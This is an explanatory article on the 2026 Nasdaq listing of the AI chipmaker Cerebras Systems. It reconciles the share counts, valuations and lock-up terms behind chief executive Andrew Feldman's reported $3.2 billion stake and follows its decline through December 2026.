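# Andrew Feldman's fortune and remarks at the Cerebras IPO

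## Cerebras, its founder and the May 2026 share sale

Cerebras Systems is an American maker of AI computers, based in Sunnyvale, California, and best known for building the largest commercial chip in the world. Andrew Feldman and four co-founders started it in 2016. Its shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 14 May 2026, and at that day's closing price the stake held by Feldman, its chief executive, was worth about $3.2 billion. Feldman explained on the business channel CNBC that day why the company had gone public, and warned that American chip manufacturing could need up to 15 years to catch up. The company's product is unusual and has very few buyers, and the share sale took nearly twenty months to happen.

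### One chip from a whole wafer

Chips are made in a factory called a fab, which prints the same circuit many times across a wafer, a thin disc of silicon, and then cuts the wafer into separate chips. Many chip companies own no fab and send their designs to a foundry, a company that makes chips for others. The largest foundry is TSMC of Taiwan.

Cerebras makes one large processor from each silicon wafer instead of cutting the wafer into many chips. Its current processor, the Wafer-Scale Engine 3, is the size of a dinner plate, with an area of 46,225 square millimetres. The largest known chip before Cerebras measured about 840 square millimetres, according to the final prospectus for the share sale (Cerebras, 2026).

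Earlier attempts to build a chip the size of a wafer had failed because of two problems. First, a fab prints a wafer one small field at a time and normally leaves the fields unconnected, because the wafer will be cut between them. Cerebras worked with TSMC on a way to wire across those gaps. Second, dirt and chance leave flaws in every wafer. The larger a chip is, the more likely it is to contain one, and a chip that fills the wafer almost certainly will. Cerebras therefore includes many spare blocks in the design so the processor can shut down a faulty part and route work around it.

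This design mainly speeds up inference, which means running an AI model after it has been trained. A language model generates text one fragment at a time, and for each fragment the processor has to fetch the model's stored numbers from memory. This often limits speed more than the arithmetic does. Graphics processors (GPUs), which Nvidia sells for the same job, keep most of those numbers in separate memory chips alongside the processor. Cerebras puts 44 gigabytes of very fast memory on the wafer itself, next to 900,000 small computing cores, and links several machines together when a model is too big for one. The company advertises answers "up to 15 times faster" than those from leading GPU systems. That is the maximum from benchmarks on openly available models, and customers with other workloads may see smaller gains.

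Cerebras owns no fab. TSMC makes all its wafers but has made no long-term commitment to supply them, and Cerebras warned investors that switching to another foundry would mean developing new manufacturing processes. Cerebras does the final packaging, assembly and testing of the wafers in Sunnyvale.

### How the company earns money

Cerebras sells its machines to customers who want them on their own premises, and rents out computing power from machines it runs in data centres. Renters can reserve capacity for a fixed term, paying whether they use it or not, or pay by the amount of text processed. In 2025 hardware brought in $358.4 million, and the cloud and other services $151.6 million. Total revenue was $510.0 million, up 76% from 2024 and about twenty times the $24.6 million of 2022.

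Very little of that money came from the big US technology companies. According to the prospectus, G42, an AI group in Abu Dhabi, supplied 85% of revenue in 2024 and 24% in 2025. The Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, also in Abu Dhabi, supplied another 62% in 2025. Accounting rules treat the university and G42 as related parties, so two connected buyers still accounted for 86% of sales. In *Cerebras CEO says AI chip demand is ‘not speculative’*, Nolan and Goldman (2026) reported Feldman's reply to worries about relying on so few buyers. He said stock-market investors understand suppliers, such as Nvidia, that have a few very large customers.

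Investors were buying shares on the prospect of new business from OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. Cerebras signed a contract with OpenAI in December 2025 and announced it the next month at a value of more than $20 billion. OpenAI agreed to buy 750 megawatts of inference capacity (computing capacity in data-centre deals is measured by the electricity it draws), with delivery in stages from 2026 to 2028. It also took an option on a further 1,250 megawatts by the end of 2030. Cerebras had not yet recorded any revenue from the deal at the time of the share sale.

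OpenAI has also lent Cerebras about $1 billion at 6% interest and could become a large shareholder. It received a warrant to buy up to 33.4 million shares at a fixed price of practically nothing. About 4.5 million of those shares became available when Cerebras received the loan. Another 5.6 million will become available once the company's average market value over 30 days passes $40 billion, or earlier if OpenAI makes certain payments. The rest depend on deliveries, and OpenAI gets the full number only if it buys all 2,000 megawatts. The warrant works much like a discount, and Cerebras must deduct its value from reported revenue, beginning in 2026. If Cerebras delivers late, OpenAI may cancel some or all of the contract.

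Reports of the company's 2025 profit differ. Bloomberg Law's *AI Chipmaker Cerebras Systems Files Publicly for US IPO* (2026) put net income at $87.9 million, but elsewhere the figure is $237.8 million. Both numbers appear a few lines apart on the same page of the accounts.

| $ million | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 290.3 | 510.0 |
| Result from operations | −101.4 | −145.9 |
| Other income or expense, net | −378.2 | +390.7 |
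| Income tax | −1.9 | −7.1 |
| **Net income or loss** | **−481.6** | **+237.8** |
| Portion for other classes of security | −3.2 | −150.0 |
| Left for common shareholders | −484.8 | +87.9 |

The company's net income was $237.8 million. While Cerebras was private, most of its investors held preferred shares, which had a claim on part of any profit. Subtracting the $150.0 million allocated to those shares leaves $87.9 million for common shareholders, the figure accountants use to calculate earnings per share. The preferred shares converted to common shares just before the listing, so the split matters little to anyone who bought afterwards.

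Neither number is a good measure of how the business performed. Cerebras lost $145.9 million on its operations in 2025, more than the year before. A $363.3 million gain on a forward contract, an agreement to complete a transaction later on terms already fixed, turned that loss into a profit. The company had recorded the contract as a liability. In 2024 the same item produced a charge of $401.3 million. Excluding that item and the cost of paying staff in shares, Cerebras calculated a net loss of $75.7 million for 2025, compared with $21.8 million for 2024.

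### Feldman before Cerebras

Feldman, who was 56 at the time of the listing, studied economics and political science at Stanford University and then earned a business degree there. He has spent his career in management and marketing at computer hardware companies. He was a vice president at Riverstone Networks, which made network equipment, from 2000 to 2003. From 2003 to 2006 he ran marketing and product management at Force10 Networks, a networking company that Dell later bought. In 2007 he became chief executive of SeaMicro, a maker of densely packed small servers. The chip company AMD bought SeaMicro in 2012, and Feldman stayed on as a corporate vice president until 2014. Sean Lie, who had been a lead hardware architect at SeaMicro and also moved to AMD, is one of his co-founders at Cerebras and its chief technology officer.

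In December 2007 Feldman pleaded guilty to one felony count of circumventing a public company's internal accounting controls during his years at Riverstone. The court sentenced him to three years of probation and a $5,000 fine, according to both the prospectus and the SEC (2008), the US securities regulator. Garfinkle (2026), in *Cerebras soars almost 70% by market close in a true blockbuster IPO*, described it as a guilty plea to "accounting fraud", which is broader than the actual charge. In 2008 Feldman settled the SEC's civil suit over the same events without admitting or denying its allegations. He accepted a permanent injunction against breaking securities law and an order to pay $289,507 plus interest.

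### The first attempt to list

An initial public offering, or IPO, is the first sale of a company's shares to the general public. The company files a registration statement with the SEC describing its business, accounts and risks. Banks called underwriters then gauge demand among large investors within a published price range. Just before trading starts, the banks and the company set the offer price, which is what buyers in the IPO pay. After that, the shares trade on an exchange at market prices. The company receives the offer price, less fees, and nothing from later trading.

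Cerebras (2024) announced the company's first registration statement on 30 September 2024, without a price range or number of shares. Investors had reason to question the company's reliance on G42, which had supplied 87% of revenue in the first half of that year. The US government had questions too, because G42 was about to become a part-owner. G42 had committed to buy $335 million of Cerebras stock by April 2025, enough for a stake of more than 5%, according to XM's *Cerebras likely to postpone IPO due to CFIUS review delay*.

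CFIUS, the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, examines foreign purchases of American companies for national security risks. G42 once had close ties to Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications company. It had to cut them and sign a security agreement with the US government before Microsoft could invest $1.5 billion in it, according to CP24's *Cerebras IPO further delayed as US national security review drags on* (2025). Cerebras and G42 voluntarily notified the committee of their own deal. They then changed its terms so that G42 would receive non-voting shares, argued that the committee had no authority over such shares, and asked to withdraw the notice. The committee was slow to act on the request, which delayed the IPO.

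On 31 March 2025 Cerebras announced that it had clearance to sell the shares to G42, according to NBC Miami's *AI chipmaker Cerebras announces CFIUS clearance, a key step toward IPO*. Instead of listing, the company raised $1.1 billion privately in September, in a round led by the fund manager Fidelity that valued it at $8.1 billion. On 3 October it withdrew its year-old registration statement. Its request to the SEC gave no reason except that it did not intend to go ahead "at this time", and SiliconANGLE's *Wafer-scale chip startup Cerebras withdraws IPO filing after $1.1B round* (2025) left open whether the fundraising and the withdrawal were connected. Later press accounts tend to attribute the withdrawal to the scrutiny of G42. That scrutiny explains the delay well enough, but the committee had finished its review six months before the withdrawal, so the review can hardly be the whole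 reason for it.

### From $115 to $311

The second attempt went much faster. Investors paid $36.23 a share in the September 2025 round and $89.02 in a further $1 billion private round, which closed in February 2026 after the OpenAI contract became public. Cerebras filed publicly for a new IPO on 17 April, and Renaissance Capital's *AI chipmaker Cerebras Systems files for an estimated $2 billion IPO* (2026) estimated that it would raise up to $2 billion.

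That estimate was out of date in less than three weeks. On 4 May Cerebras (2026) offered 28 million shares at $115 to $125 each, which would have raised up to $3.5 billion. A week later it increased the offering to 30 million shares at $150 to $160. On the evening of 13 May it set the offer price at $185, above that range, for a total of $5.55 billion.

The underwriters also exercised their full option to buy 4.5 million extra shares at the same price. Cerebras (2026) confirmed this when the sale closed on 15 May, reporting a final total of 34.5 million shares and about $6.38 billion. The $5.55 billion figure in some reports was correct on the night of the pricing but excludes the extra shares. The company kept roughly $6.2 billion after the banks' fees and other costs.

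Cerebras shares opened at $350 on 14 May, 89% above the offer price. They peaked near $386, more than double what IPO buyers had paid the night before, and closed at $311.07, 68% above the offer price. At that close, the buyers of the 34.5 million new shares had a combined paper gain of about $4.3 billion, money Cerebras might have raised for itself if it had been able to sell at the market price.

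Valuations of Cerebras from that week can't always be compared directly, because they use different share counts. SiliconANGLE's *Cerebras stock jumps 68% from initial offering price* (2026) gave $56.4 billion at the offer price and $67 billion at the first-day close, a difference of 19%, although the shares rose 68% that day. The $67 billion covers the roughly 215 million shares outstanding, meaning those that someone already held. The $56.4 billion is fully diluted, so it also includes shares that staff options, stock awards and warrants such as OpenAI's could create later. Based on shares outstanding alone, Cerebras was valued at about $39.8 billion at the offer price.

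## What the $3.2 billion figure measures

Bloomberg's *Cerebras CEO Is Worth $3.2 Billion After Year’s Largest IPO* (2026) put Feldman's stake at $3.2 billion on the evening of 14 May. At the first-day close of $311.07, that is about 10.3 million shares. The figure is a paper value, meaning shares multiplied by the market price, whether or not the holder could sell at that price. No tax due on a sale has been deducted, and about a quarter of the value comes from shares that Feldman had the right to buy but did not yet own.

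### Counting Feldman's shares

The 10.3 million figure comes from Cerebras' *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1* (2026), the draft prospectus of 4 May, which listed Feldman's holding as 10,251,952 shares. The Next Web's *Cerebras files updated IPO terms* valued them at up to $1.28 billion, using the top of the price range at the time. Cerebras offered only new shares in the IPO and Feldman sold none of his, so the rise to $3.2 billion ten days after the filing came entirely from a higher share price.

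In the final prospectus, Cerebras (2026) lowered Feldman's count to 10,144,876 shares, 107,076 fewer than in the 4 May draft, which had ignored tax withholding. Feldman was due 210,429 shares from stock awards, which are promises of free shares to an employee who stays long enough. Such shares are taxable income when they arrive, so Cerebras kept some of them and paid the tax in cash. A week after the 4 May draft, Cerebras (2026) assumed a withholding rate of 44.3%, which left Feldman with 10,158,635 shares. The final count reflects the rate he chose, about 51%.

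The correction makes almost no difference to the headline:

| Value in $ billion | Offer price ($185) | Opening price ($350) | First-day close ($311.07) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 May draft: 10,251,952 shares | 1.90 | 3.59 | 3.19 |
| Final prospectus: 10,144,876 shares | 1.88 | 3.55 | 3.16 |
| Final prospectus without options: 7,653,210 shares | 1.42 | 2.68 | 2.38 |

Leaving out the options makes a much larger difference. An option is a right to buy a share at a fixed price, and American disclosure rules treat people as owners of any shares they could obtain within 60 days. Feldman's total therefore includes 2,491,666 shares that he could buy by exercising options. Those shares were worth $775 million at the first-day close, and he would have paid only about $8.8 million for them, because the exercise prices were between $2.40 and $7.89. Counting them at nearly full value is therefore reasonable.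 The shares he already held, including 100,000 in two family trusts, were worth $2.4 billion.

Forbes' *AI Chipmaker Cerebras’ CEO Is Now Worth $3.4 Billion After Long-Awaited IPO* (2026), published the same day, gives a figure about $240 million higher, most likely because of timing. A stake of 10.14 million shares is worth $3.4 billion at about $335 a share, and Cerebras traded at that price as it fell from the day's peak of about $386. Bloomberg's story is timestamped 4:27 pm in New York, after trading had ended.

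The $3.4 billion could also include other assets, since Feldman had helped to sell three companies before Cerebras went public. Adding the options and stock awards he had yet to earn, with half of the awards held back for tax, also gives about $3.4 billion. The arithmetic fits all of these explanations, so it doesn't show which one is right.

### Why the company was worth $67 billion or $95 billion

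Bloomberg valued Cerebras at roughly $67 billion at the first-day close, while JBizNews' *Cerebras Lights Up Wall Street With 68% Debut, Mints Two Billionaires* valued it at roughly $95 billion. At the closing price of $311.07, those valuations imply about 215 million and 305 million shares, respectively.

Bloomberg counted only shares outstanding. It had explained this method three days earlier in *AI Chipmaker Cerebras Seeks $4.8 Billion in Upsized US IPO* (2026), which valued Cerebras at $34.4 billion at $160 a share. Dividing that value by the price also gives 215 million shares, and the final prospectus lists 215,110,345.

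The $95 billion is close to a fully diluted value. Cerebras listed the options, stock awards and warrants separately, so it is possible to rebuild the count:

| | Million shares |
|---|---|
| Shares outstanding after the IPO, as stated in the prospectus | 215.1 |
| Stock options | 28.4 |
| Stock awards that depend on time served | 15.7 |
| Performance awards for Feldman and Lie | 9.0 |
| OpenAI's warrant | 33.4 |
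| Another warrant, with an exercise price of $100 a share | 2.7 |
| Non-voting shares issued after 31 December 2025 | 3.7 |
| **Total** | **308.0** |

At the first-day close 308 million shares come to $95.8 billion, so the press figure must include nearly everything on the list.

Neither total is quite what an investor would want. The $67 billion is slightly low even as a value for the existing shares, because it leaves out the 3.7 million non-voting shares in the table and the underwriters' 4.5 million extra shares. Adding both gives about 223 million shares and $69.5 billion. The $67 billion also leaves out the stock options, which their holders will almost certainly exercise because the average exercise price is $4.97.

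The $95 billion figure, by contrast, counts too many shares. It includes OpenAI's whole warrant and the founders' performance awards, although most of those shares depend on future purchases or on a much higher company value. Counting existing shares, options and the awards that only require people to stay in their jobs gives about 267 million shares, worth $83 billion, which is probably the fairest of these values for the first day.

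Feldman's $3.2 billion is the same under all of them because it depends only on the number of shares he holds and their price. His percentage of the company changes.

### From 5.5% to 3.3%

JBizNews reported that Feldman owned roughly 5.5% of Cerebras. The Information's *Cerebras IPO Winners Include Foundation, Benchmark—and OpenAI* used the same percentage and valued his stake at $1.9 billion at the offer price. That percentage was correct only before the IPO. In the 4 May draft, Feldman held 5.5% of the Class B shares, which made up nearly all of the company's stock at that point, and 5.4% of all shares.

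The IPO created 30 million new shares, which reduced Feldman's percentage stake although he sold nothing. The 10.25 million shares listed for him in the draft were 4.8% of the 215.1 million outstanding. Cerebras reported 4.6% in the final prospectus, using a lower count of his shares and adding his options to both his holdings and the company total. He had about 3.3% of the roughly 305 million shares used to calculate the $95 billion valuation.

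Applying these percentages to the wrong valuation produces large errors. Multiplying the 5.5% and $95 billion reported by JBizNews would put Feldman's fortune at $5.2 billion, and even 5.5% of $67 billion is $3.7 billion. The 4.6% figure goes with the $67 billion valuation, and 3.3% goes with $95 billion. Both calculations give about $3.1 billion, and rounding explains most of the difference from $3.2 billion.

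### Stock that the figure leaves out

Feldman's options and stock awards vest, or become his to keep, in monthly portions. The $3.2 billion includes the portions that would vest by 30 May 2026 but not the later ones.

About 957,000 shares from his stock awards were still unvested after that date. They came from three grants:

- 400,000 shares in February 2025, vesting over four years
- 500,000 shares in February 2026, vesting over five years, which the board intended to bring his stake into line with the top 10% of comparable executives
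- 243,902 shares in February 2026, vesting over four years, as a yearly award

At the first-day close, the unvested part was worth about $298 million before tax. Feldman also had about 358,000 unvested options, worth roughly $110 million after the cost of exercising them. Including both would have raised the $3.2 billion figure to about $3.6 billion. He has to keep working at Cerebras to receive them.

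A much larger award depends on the company's market value. In February 2026 the board granted Feldman up to 5.7 million performance shares, which would have been worth about $1.8 billion at the first-day close. None had vested, and the $3.2 billion figure, which counts 10.14 million shares, excludes them. They vest in three equal parts of 1.9 million when the company's market value averages at least $75 billion, $150 billion and $250 billion over 90 trading days. No part can vest until six months after the IPO. Feldman must still be chief executive when each part vests, and he loses any shares that have not vested after nine years.

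The difficulty of reaching these targets depends on which shares count towards the market value. The prospectus defines that value as the share price multiplied by the number of Class A shares, the class sold in the IPO. About 45 million Class A shares existed after the listing, including some 10.8 million converted from staff holdings, and they were worth only $14 billion at the first-day close. Under that definition, the price would have to pass $1,600 to reach the $75 billion target, unless many more shares became Class A first. The definition may just be loosely drafted, since a similar test in OpenAI's warrant explicitly counts every class. If all 223 million outstanding shares count, the target requires an average price of about $336, only 8% above the first-day close.

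### Shares and votes

Feldman's share of the votes is larger than his share of the company. Cerebras has three classes of common stock with equal rights to dividends and assets. A Class A share carries one vote, a Class B share carries 20, and a Class N share carries none. IPO buyers received Class A shares, while the founders and the funds that invested before the IPO held Class B shares.

The 30 million shares in the basic offering made up about 14% of the company but carried 0.8% of the votes. Feldman had 4.6% of the shares and 5.4% of the votes, according to Cerebras. Both of his percentages include options, which carry no votes until he exercises them. Without the options, he could cast about 4.1% of the votes.

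Feldman has far too few votes to control the company. The extra votes attached to Class B stock protect everyone who invested before the IPO, and several of those investors hold more of it than he does. Funds managed by Fidelity had 10.9% of the votes, twice his total. The directors, executives and largest shareholders together had 50.8%, so they could win a vote if they all agreed.

Feldman's voting power could grow without him buying more stock. A Class B share normally becomes a Class A share when its owner sells it, losing 19 of its 20 votes. If every other Class B holder sold half of their shares and Feldman kept all of his, his voting power would rise from 5.4% to nearly 10%, while his economic stake stayed the same. His own Class B shares convert if he dies or becomes incapacitated, or six months after he stops being both an employee and a director.

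### Sean Lie's stake

Feldman's co-founder Sean Lie also became a billionaire on paper that day. JBizNews valued his holdings at nearly $1.7 billion, and the final prospectus supports this:

| | Feldman | Lie |
|---|---|---|
| Shares held, including family holdings | 7,653,210 | 4,364,314 |
| Options exercisable by 30 May 2026 | 2,491,666 | 983,333 |
| **Total** | **10,144,876** | **5,347,647** |
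| Value at the first-day close | $3.16 billion | $1.66 billion |
| Percentage of shares outstanding | 4.6% | 2.4% |
| Percentage of votes | 5.4% | 2.8% |
| Unvested stock awards | about 957,000 | about 726,000 |
| Performance award | 5,700,000 | 3,300,000 |

Lie's stake was a little over half the size of Feldman's, and options made up 18% of it, compared with 25% of Feldman's. Without options, Lie's shares were worth about $1.36 billion. His $1.7 billion total includes 180,600 shares held by his spouse. It likewise excludes his performance award, which has the same three targets as Feldman's.

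## What became of the fortune after the first day

At the start of December 2026, Feldman's stake was worth about $1.3 billion, roughly 60% less than on the first day. His known open-market sales under a trading plan came to less than 3% of the stake, so the earlier gain and nearly all of the loss were on paper.

On 21 August Feldman paid about $1.5 million to exercise options on 237,559 shares and sold the shares the same day for $47.3 million. His realised gain was about $45.8 million before tax, and later changes in the share price don't affect it. They do affect the paper value of the roughly 9.9 million shares and options he kept, which were worth nearly $2 billion at that day's prices and about half as much by the end of November.

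### Who could sell, and when

Feldman couldn't sell his shares in the first weeks. Before an IPO, insiders and early investors normally sign a lock-up, an agreement not to sell for a set time, so that their shares don't all reach the market at once. In the final prospectus, Cerebras set the lock-up at 180 days, ending on 9 November 2026, or two trading days after the third-quarter results if that came sooner. The directors, executives and other holders who signed with the underwriters held 71.4% of the stock. Similar agreements with the company covered the rest, so practically every pre-IPO share was locked.

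The agreement also barred holders from pledging shares as security for a loan. It allowed gifts, transfers to family trusts and some sales to pay tax.

Cerebras released the shares in stages:

| Date in 2026 | Who could sell | Newly released shares (up to) |
|---|---|---|
| 14 May | Employees below executive level | 2.5 million |
| 15 May | Employees below executive level | 2.5 million |
| 25 June | Directors, executives and outside holders | 27.7 million |
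| Two trading days after the August results | All groups | 36.4 million |
| 19 August, 2 and 16 September | All groups | 14.6 million each time |
| 30 September, 14 and 28 October | All groups | 19.4 million each time |
| 9 November | All groups | The remainder, about 47 million |

Only the 15 May release depended on the share price. It required the shares to close their first day more than 33% above the offer price, or above $246.05, which they easily did. Otherwise, employees would have waited until June for their second batch.

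Ordinary employees could sell 15% of their eligible stock in the first two days, while Feldman had to wait six weeks. The 7.5% an employee could sell on the first day was worth more at that day's close than the final 21.5% was on 10 November, the day after the lock-up ended.

Federal rules also limit how much directors and executives can sell. In any three months, each may sell no more than 1% of the Class A shares or an average week's trading volume, whichever is greater. Ryder (2026), in *Cerebras Systems (NASDAQ:CBRS) Stock Price Up 7.9%*, put average trading in November at about 8 million shares a day. That is around 40 million shares a week, four times Feldman's whole stake, so this rule would hardly have restricted him. But a chief executive trying to sell everything would probably have pushed the price down, which is one reason the stake's paper value was not equivalent to cash.

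### What Feldman sold and gave away

Company insiders must report their trades to the SEC on Form 4. Feldman's report for 21 August, Cerebras' *Statement of Changes in Beneficial Ownership* (2026), shows that he sold 237,559 shares at prices from about $196 to $210. He also gave 50,000 shares, worth roughly $10 million, to a donor-advised fund, an account at a charity from which the donor recommends grants to other charities.

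Feldman made the sale under a Rule 10b5-1 plan he adopted on 20 May, six days after the listing. Under such a plan, an insider gives a broker instructions in advance, while he has no important private information. This protects him from the charge of trading on news he learns later. Executives have to wait at least 90 days before the first trade, which here meant 18 August. The timing of the sale is therefore weak evidence of what Feldman thought of the company in August.

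Two smaller sales are known, both from reports in InsiderTrades' *Insider Selling* series. Feldman sold about $5.9 million of stock on 18 August to cover tax on vested awards, and 37,441 shares on 4 September at an average of $210.46, for $7.9 million. The sales of 21 August and 4 September total exactly 275,000 shares, so the later one probably filled the rest of the same order.

The three sales brought in about $61 million before tax. Neither the prospectus's note on Feldman's holdings nor his August report mentions any pledged shares.

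Reports of Feldman's trades can make them look much bigger than they were. The August sale was 2.3% of his whole stake, but InsiderTrades' *Cerebras Systems (NASDAQ:CBRS) CEO Sells $47,338,381.93 in Stock* describes it as a 93.38% decrease in his position. That percentage covers only Class A shares in his own name, and he keeps nearly all of his stock as Class B, converting it just before a sale. By the time of the August sale, the lock-up had released 38% of his eligible stock, so he sold only about 6% of what he was free to sell.

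The August report gives him 13.9 million Class B shares, far more than the prospectus did, probably because it includes stock he had not yet earned. Adding his 5.7 million performance shares and 957,000 unvested awards to the Class B shares he held directly in May gives 14.2 million, close to the report's figure.

Other executives sold larger parts of their holdings. Lie sold 710,247 shares for about $147.6 million, according to InsiderTrades' *Sean Lie Sells 16,293 Shares of Cerebras Systems (NASDAQ:CBRS) Stock*. That was about 13% of his stake at the IPO. *Insider Selling* (Johansen, 2026) reports that Dhiraj Mallick, the chief operating officer, sold 396,000 shares at an average of $204.04 on 29 September. He received $80.8 million, more than Feldman did from his three known sales. Within six weeks of Mallick's sale, the share price had more than halved.

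### From $311 to $126

The table uses the final prospectus's figure of 10,144,876 shares throughout, so only the price changes. Feldman disposed of 325,000 shares through the plan sales and the gift, but he also earned new stock each month, so the true values differ by only a few per cent.

| Date in 2026 | Share price | Value of the stake | Events |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 May, close | $311.07 | $3.16 billion | First day of trading |
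| 23 June, close | about $224 | $2.27 billion | First-quarter results due that evening |
| 23 June, evening | about $202 | $2.05 billion | Forecast of lower margins |
| 26 June, during trading | $162 to $169 | $1.64 to $1.72 billion | Day after the first release for executives and investors |
| Early July | about $205 | $2.08 billion | Partial recovery |
| About 12 August | $262.06 | $2.66 billion | Shortly before second-quarter results |
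| 21 August, average sale | $199.27 | $2.02 billion | Large quarterly loss and two lock-up releases |
| 4 September, average sale | $210.46 | $2.14 billion | Two days after another release |
| 29 September, average sale | $204.04 | $2.07 billion | Day before another release |
| 6 November, close | about $90 | $0.91 billion | Fall in technology shares, after three more releases |
| 10 November, close | about $94 | $0.95 billion | Day after the lock-up ended |
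| 11 November, close | about $102 | $1.03 billion | Day before third-quarter results |
| Mid-November | $108.72 | $1.10 billion | Third-quarter results and Microsoft deal |
| 30 November, close | about $100 | $1.01 billion | Day before the Nvidia announcement |
| 1 December, 10:40 am | $126.11 | $1.28 billion | Partnership with Nvidia |

The shares had already lost more than a quarter of their first-day value when Cerebras published its first results as a public company. Wheatley (2026), in *Shares of AI chipmaker Cerebras sink following first earnings report*, reported that first-quarter revenue had risen 92% to $193 million, more than analysts expected. But investors reacted to the company's forecast that its core gross margin, roughly the part of revenue left after the direct cost of what it sells, would fall from 46.5% to between 36% and 38%. The shares dropped 10% that evening.

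The shares kept falling. A Form 4 from another insider, published by Cerebras (2026), records a sale at $189.36 on 25 June and several at $162 to $169 the next day. The lock-up had released up to 27.7 million shares on 25 June. Only about 39.5 million, including those sold in the IPO, could trade freely before then, so the supply grew by as much as 70% that morning. The margin forecast explains the first drop. The extra supply is a likely cause of the second, although the two events came too close together to separate their effects clearly.

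The share price had recovered to $262.06 by about 12 August, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *CBRS Archives*. Cerebras then reported a second-quarter loss of $2.98 a share, when analysts had expected 21 cents. Much of that loss was probably an accounting charge. Many staff awards required both time served and a stock-market listing, so the IPO made Cerebras record the cost of several years' service at once. Revenue rose 74% to $209.9 million. Up to 51 million more shares came out of the lock-up in the same few days, and Feldman sold shares on 21 August at prices about 24% below the 12 August level.

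The largest fall came in the autumn, when Cerebras had no quarterly results to report. From 29 September to 6 November the price dropped by more than half, to about $90, which put Feldman's stake below $1 billion. The lock-up released up to 58 million shares over those weeks, but other technology shares were falling too. The Information's *Cerebras’ Lockups Hold a Lesson for Anthropic Employees* described a sell-off after the US elections in early November and said Cerebras had already fallen sharply before it. Nvidia, which had no lock-up to end, closed on 11 November about 29% below its October peak, according to EconoTimes' *Cerebras Stock Adds 12.7% but Remains About 45% Below IPO Price* (2026). The wider market therefore probably explains part of the Cerebras decline, but not all of it.

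Cerebras shares rose 12.7% between 6 and 11 November, while Nvidia lost 6.9%, even though investors often expect a share price to fall when a lock-up ends. About four-fifths of the locked stock was already free by 9 November, and investors had known the release date for the rest since May.

Cerebras reported third-quarter results on 12 November. Revenue rose 55% to $210.8 million, slightly below forecasts, and the company lost 67 cents a share, far more than the 14 cents analysts expected. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Cerebras Systems CBRS Q3 2026* (2026) attributed much of the loss to $155.1 million of stock-based pay. Hardware sales fell, but revenue from cloud and other services more than tripled to $141.9 million. Wheatley's *Surging AI chip revenue and Microsoft deal boost Cerebras Systems stock* (2026) reported that Cerebras also raised its forecast for the year and announced a deal with Microsoft,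 and that its shares rose 17%. Feldman told CNBC that revenue from Microsoft could begin in the first quarter of 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Cerebras Core Revenue Beats Forecasts as Microsoft Deal Could Add 2027 Sales* (2026).

Most of that rise had gone by the end of the month. On 1 December Cerebras and Nvidia announced a multiyear partnership in which Nvidia's systems will process the user's prompt and Cerebras machines will generate the answer. Inquisitr's *Cerebras shares jump more than 19% on multiyear AI inference deal* (2026) collected reports of gains between 19% and 27% during the day, or prices of about $118 to $126. Even the top of that range was 32% below the offer price, so an investor who bought in the IPO and held on had lost money. Feldman was still far ahead because he had paid a few dollars a share or less for his options.

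His performance award had become harder to earn. Even if every outstanding share counts towards the first target of $75 billion, the average share price would have to be more than two and a half times the 1 December price.

### Fortune's $21.7 billion

On 24 November, Fortune's *CEO of $21 billion Cerebras says it’s minted 1,000 employees into millionaires* (Burleigh, 2026) described Cerebras as a $21.7 billion company and repeated the $3.2 billion estimate of Feldman's stake after the IPO. The stake estimate is six months older than the company figure, so the two shouldn't be used together.

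Dividing Fortune's figure of $21.7 billion by the 215.1 million shares outstanding after the IPO gives about $101 a share. That is consistent with market prices at the time. InTickers' *Cerebras Systems Inc. (CBRS) Stock Analysis* gave a price of $108.72 in mid-November, and the shares closed near $100 on the 30th. A fully diluted count of 308 million shares would imply a price of only $70, lower than any in the table, so Fortune's figure covers only existing shares. At $101 a share, Feldman's stake was worth $1.02 billion, so he was still narrowly a billionaire.

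### A thousand millionaires

Burleigh's article covered Feldman's remarks on the interview channel *Sourcery with Molly O'Shea*. "We made more than a thousand millionaires," he said of his staff, adding that he was really proud of it. He also said that large gains and losses in personal wealth are both stressful, and that employees shouldn't watch daily prices they can't control. At an earlier company, his own wealth had once changed by more in a day than his father had earned in a lifetime. His father used to call him every day to ask why the stock was down.

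The claim depends on how many people Cerebras employs and which share price Feldman had in mind, but he didn't specify either. The lock-up terms show how much stock the staff had. The 2.5 million shares released on the first day were 7.5% of the eligible stock of employees below executive level, so their eligible stock totaled about 33 million shares, including options and awards due to vest by 9 November. Cerebras expected to withhold about 47% of the awards that vested at the IPO to cover taxes, which gives a rough idea of how much employees could keep.

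| Share price | Shares needed for $1 million | Part of staff stock needed for 1,000 millionaires | The same after 47% tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| $311.07 (first-day close) | 3,215 | 10% | 18% |
| $185 (offer price) | 5,405 | 16% | 31% |
| About $100 (30 November) | about 10,000 | 30% | 57% |

These figures ignore the cost of exercising options, which averaged about $5 a share. At the first-day close there was easily enough stock for a thousand millionaires, even though long-serving staff presumably held much more than recent recruits. At the end of November, a thousand people would have needed to hold 57% of the stock, split almost evenly, to have $1 million each after tax, so it is hard to believe that a thousand people who had sold nothing were still millionaires. Later changes in the share price did not affect the money made by those who sold in May.

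The number of staff who were millionaires in May is less certain. Cerebras had 1,386 registered holders of its Class B stock at the end of 2025, but they included investment funds and may have included former employees. Staff with only options or unvested awards weren't on the register. More than a thousand staff millionaires is therefore plausible, particularly if Feldman was counting former employees, but these figures can't confirm it.

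Employees' large gains came from options and stock awards, mostly granted while Cerebras was private. The employee share purchase plan Burleigh mentioned, which offers stock at a discount of up to 15%, can't have produced the millionaires, because it began only with the IPO and limits each employee to $25,000 of stock a year.

Feldman advised employees with most of their wealth in one company to sell some of their shares, and said that selling was not a judgement on the company. He said many private companies let employees sell a little before a listing. Cerebras had done so itself, waiving its right to buy the shares first when holders sold privately from 2023 onwards. Its employees could also have followed his advice in May by selling the shares released from the lock-up, at around $300 each.

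At the end of November, Feldman had about $1 billion in Cerebras stock and had received $61 million from his three known sales. Leaving aside tax and anything he owned from earlier companies, about 94% of his wealth was in one stock, close to the 95% he had called unwise for an employee. However, investors often want a founder to keep a large stake, and heavy selling by a chief executive may alarm them more than heavy selling by an engineer.

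### Was it a windfall?

The word "windfall" fits a founder's shares poorly because it implies a large gain that comes by luck or without much effort. Feldman had worked on Cerebras for about ten years. In their letter to investors at the front of the prospectus, the founders wrote that they had "failed for a long time" to make the chip work, and that customers showed little interest when the first systems arrived in 2020. Some of his options dated from 2019 and would have been worthless if the company had failed. His salary in 2025 was $450,000, so the shares were by far the largest part of his reward for taking that risk.
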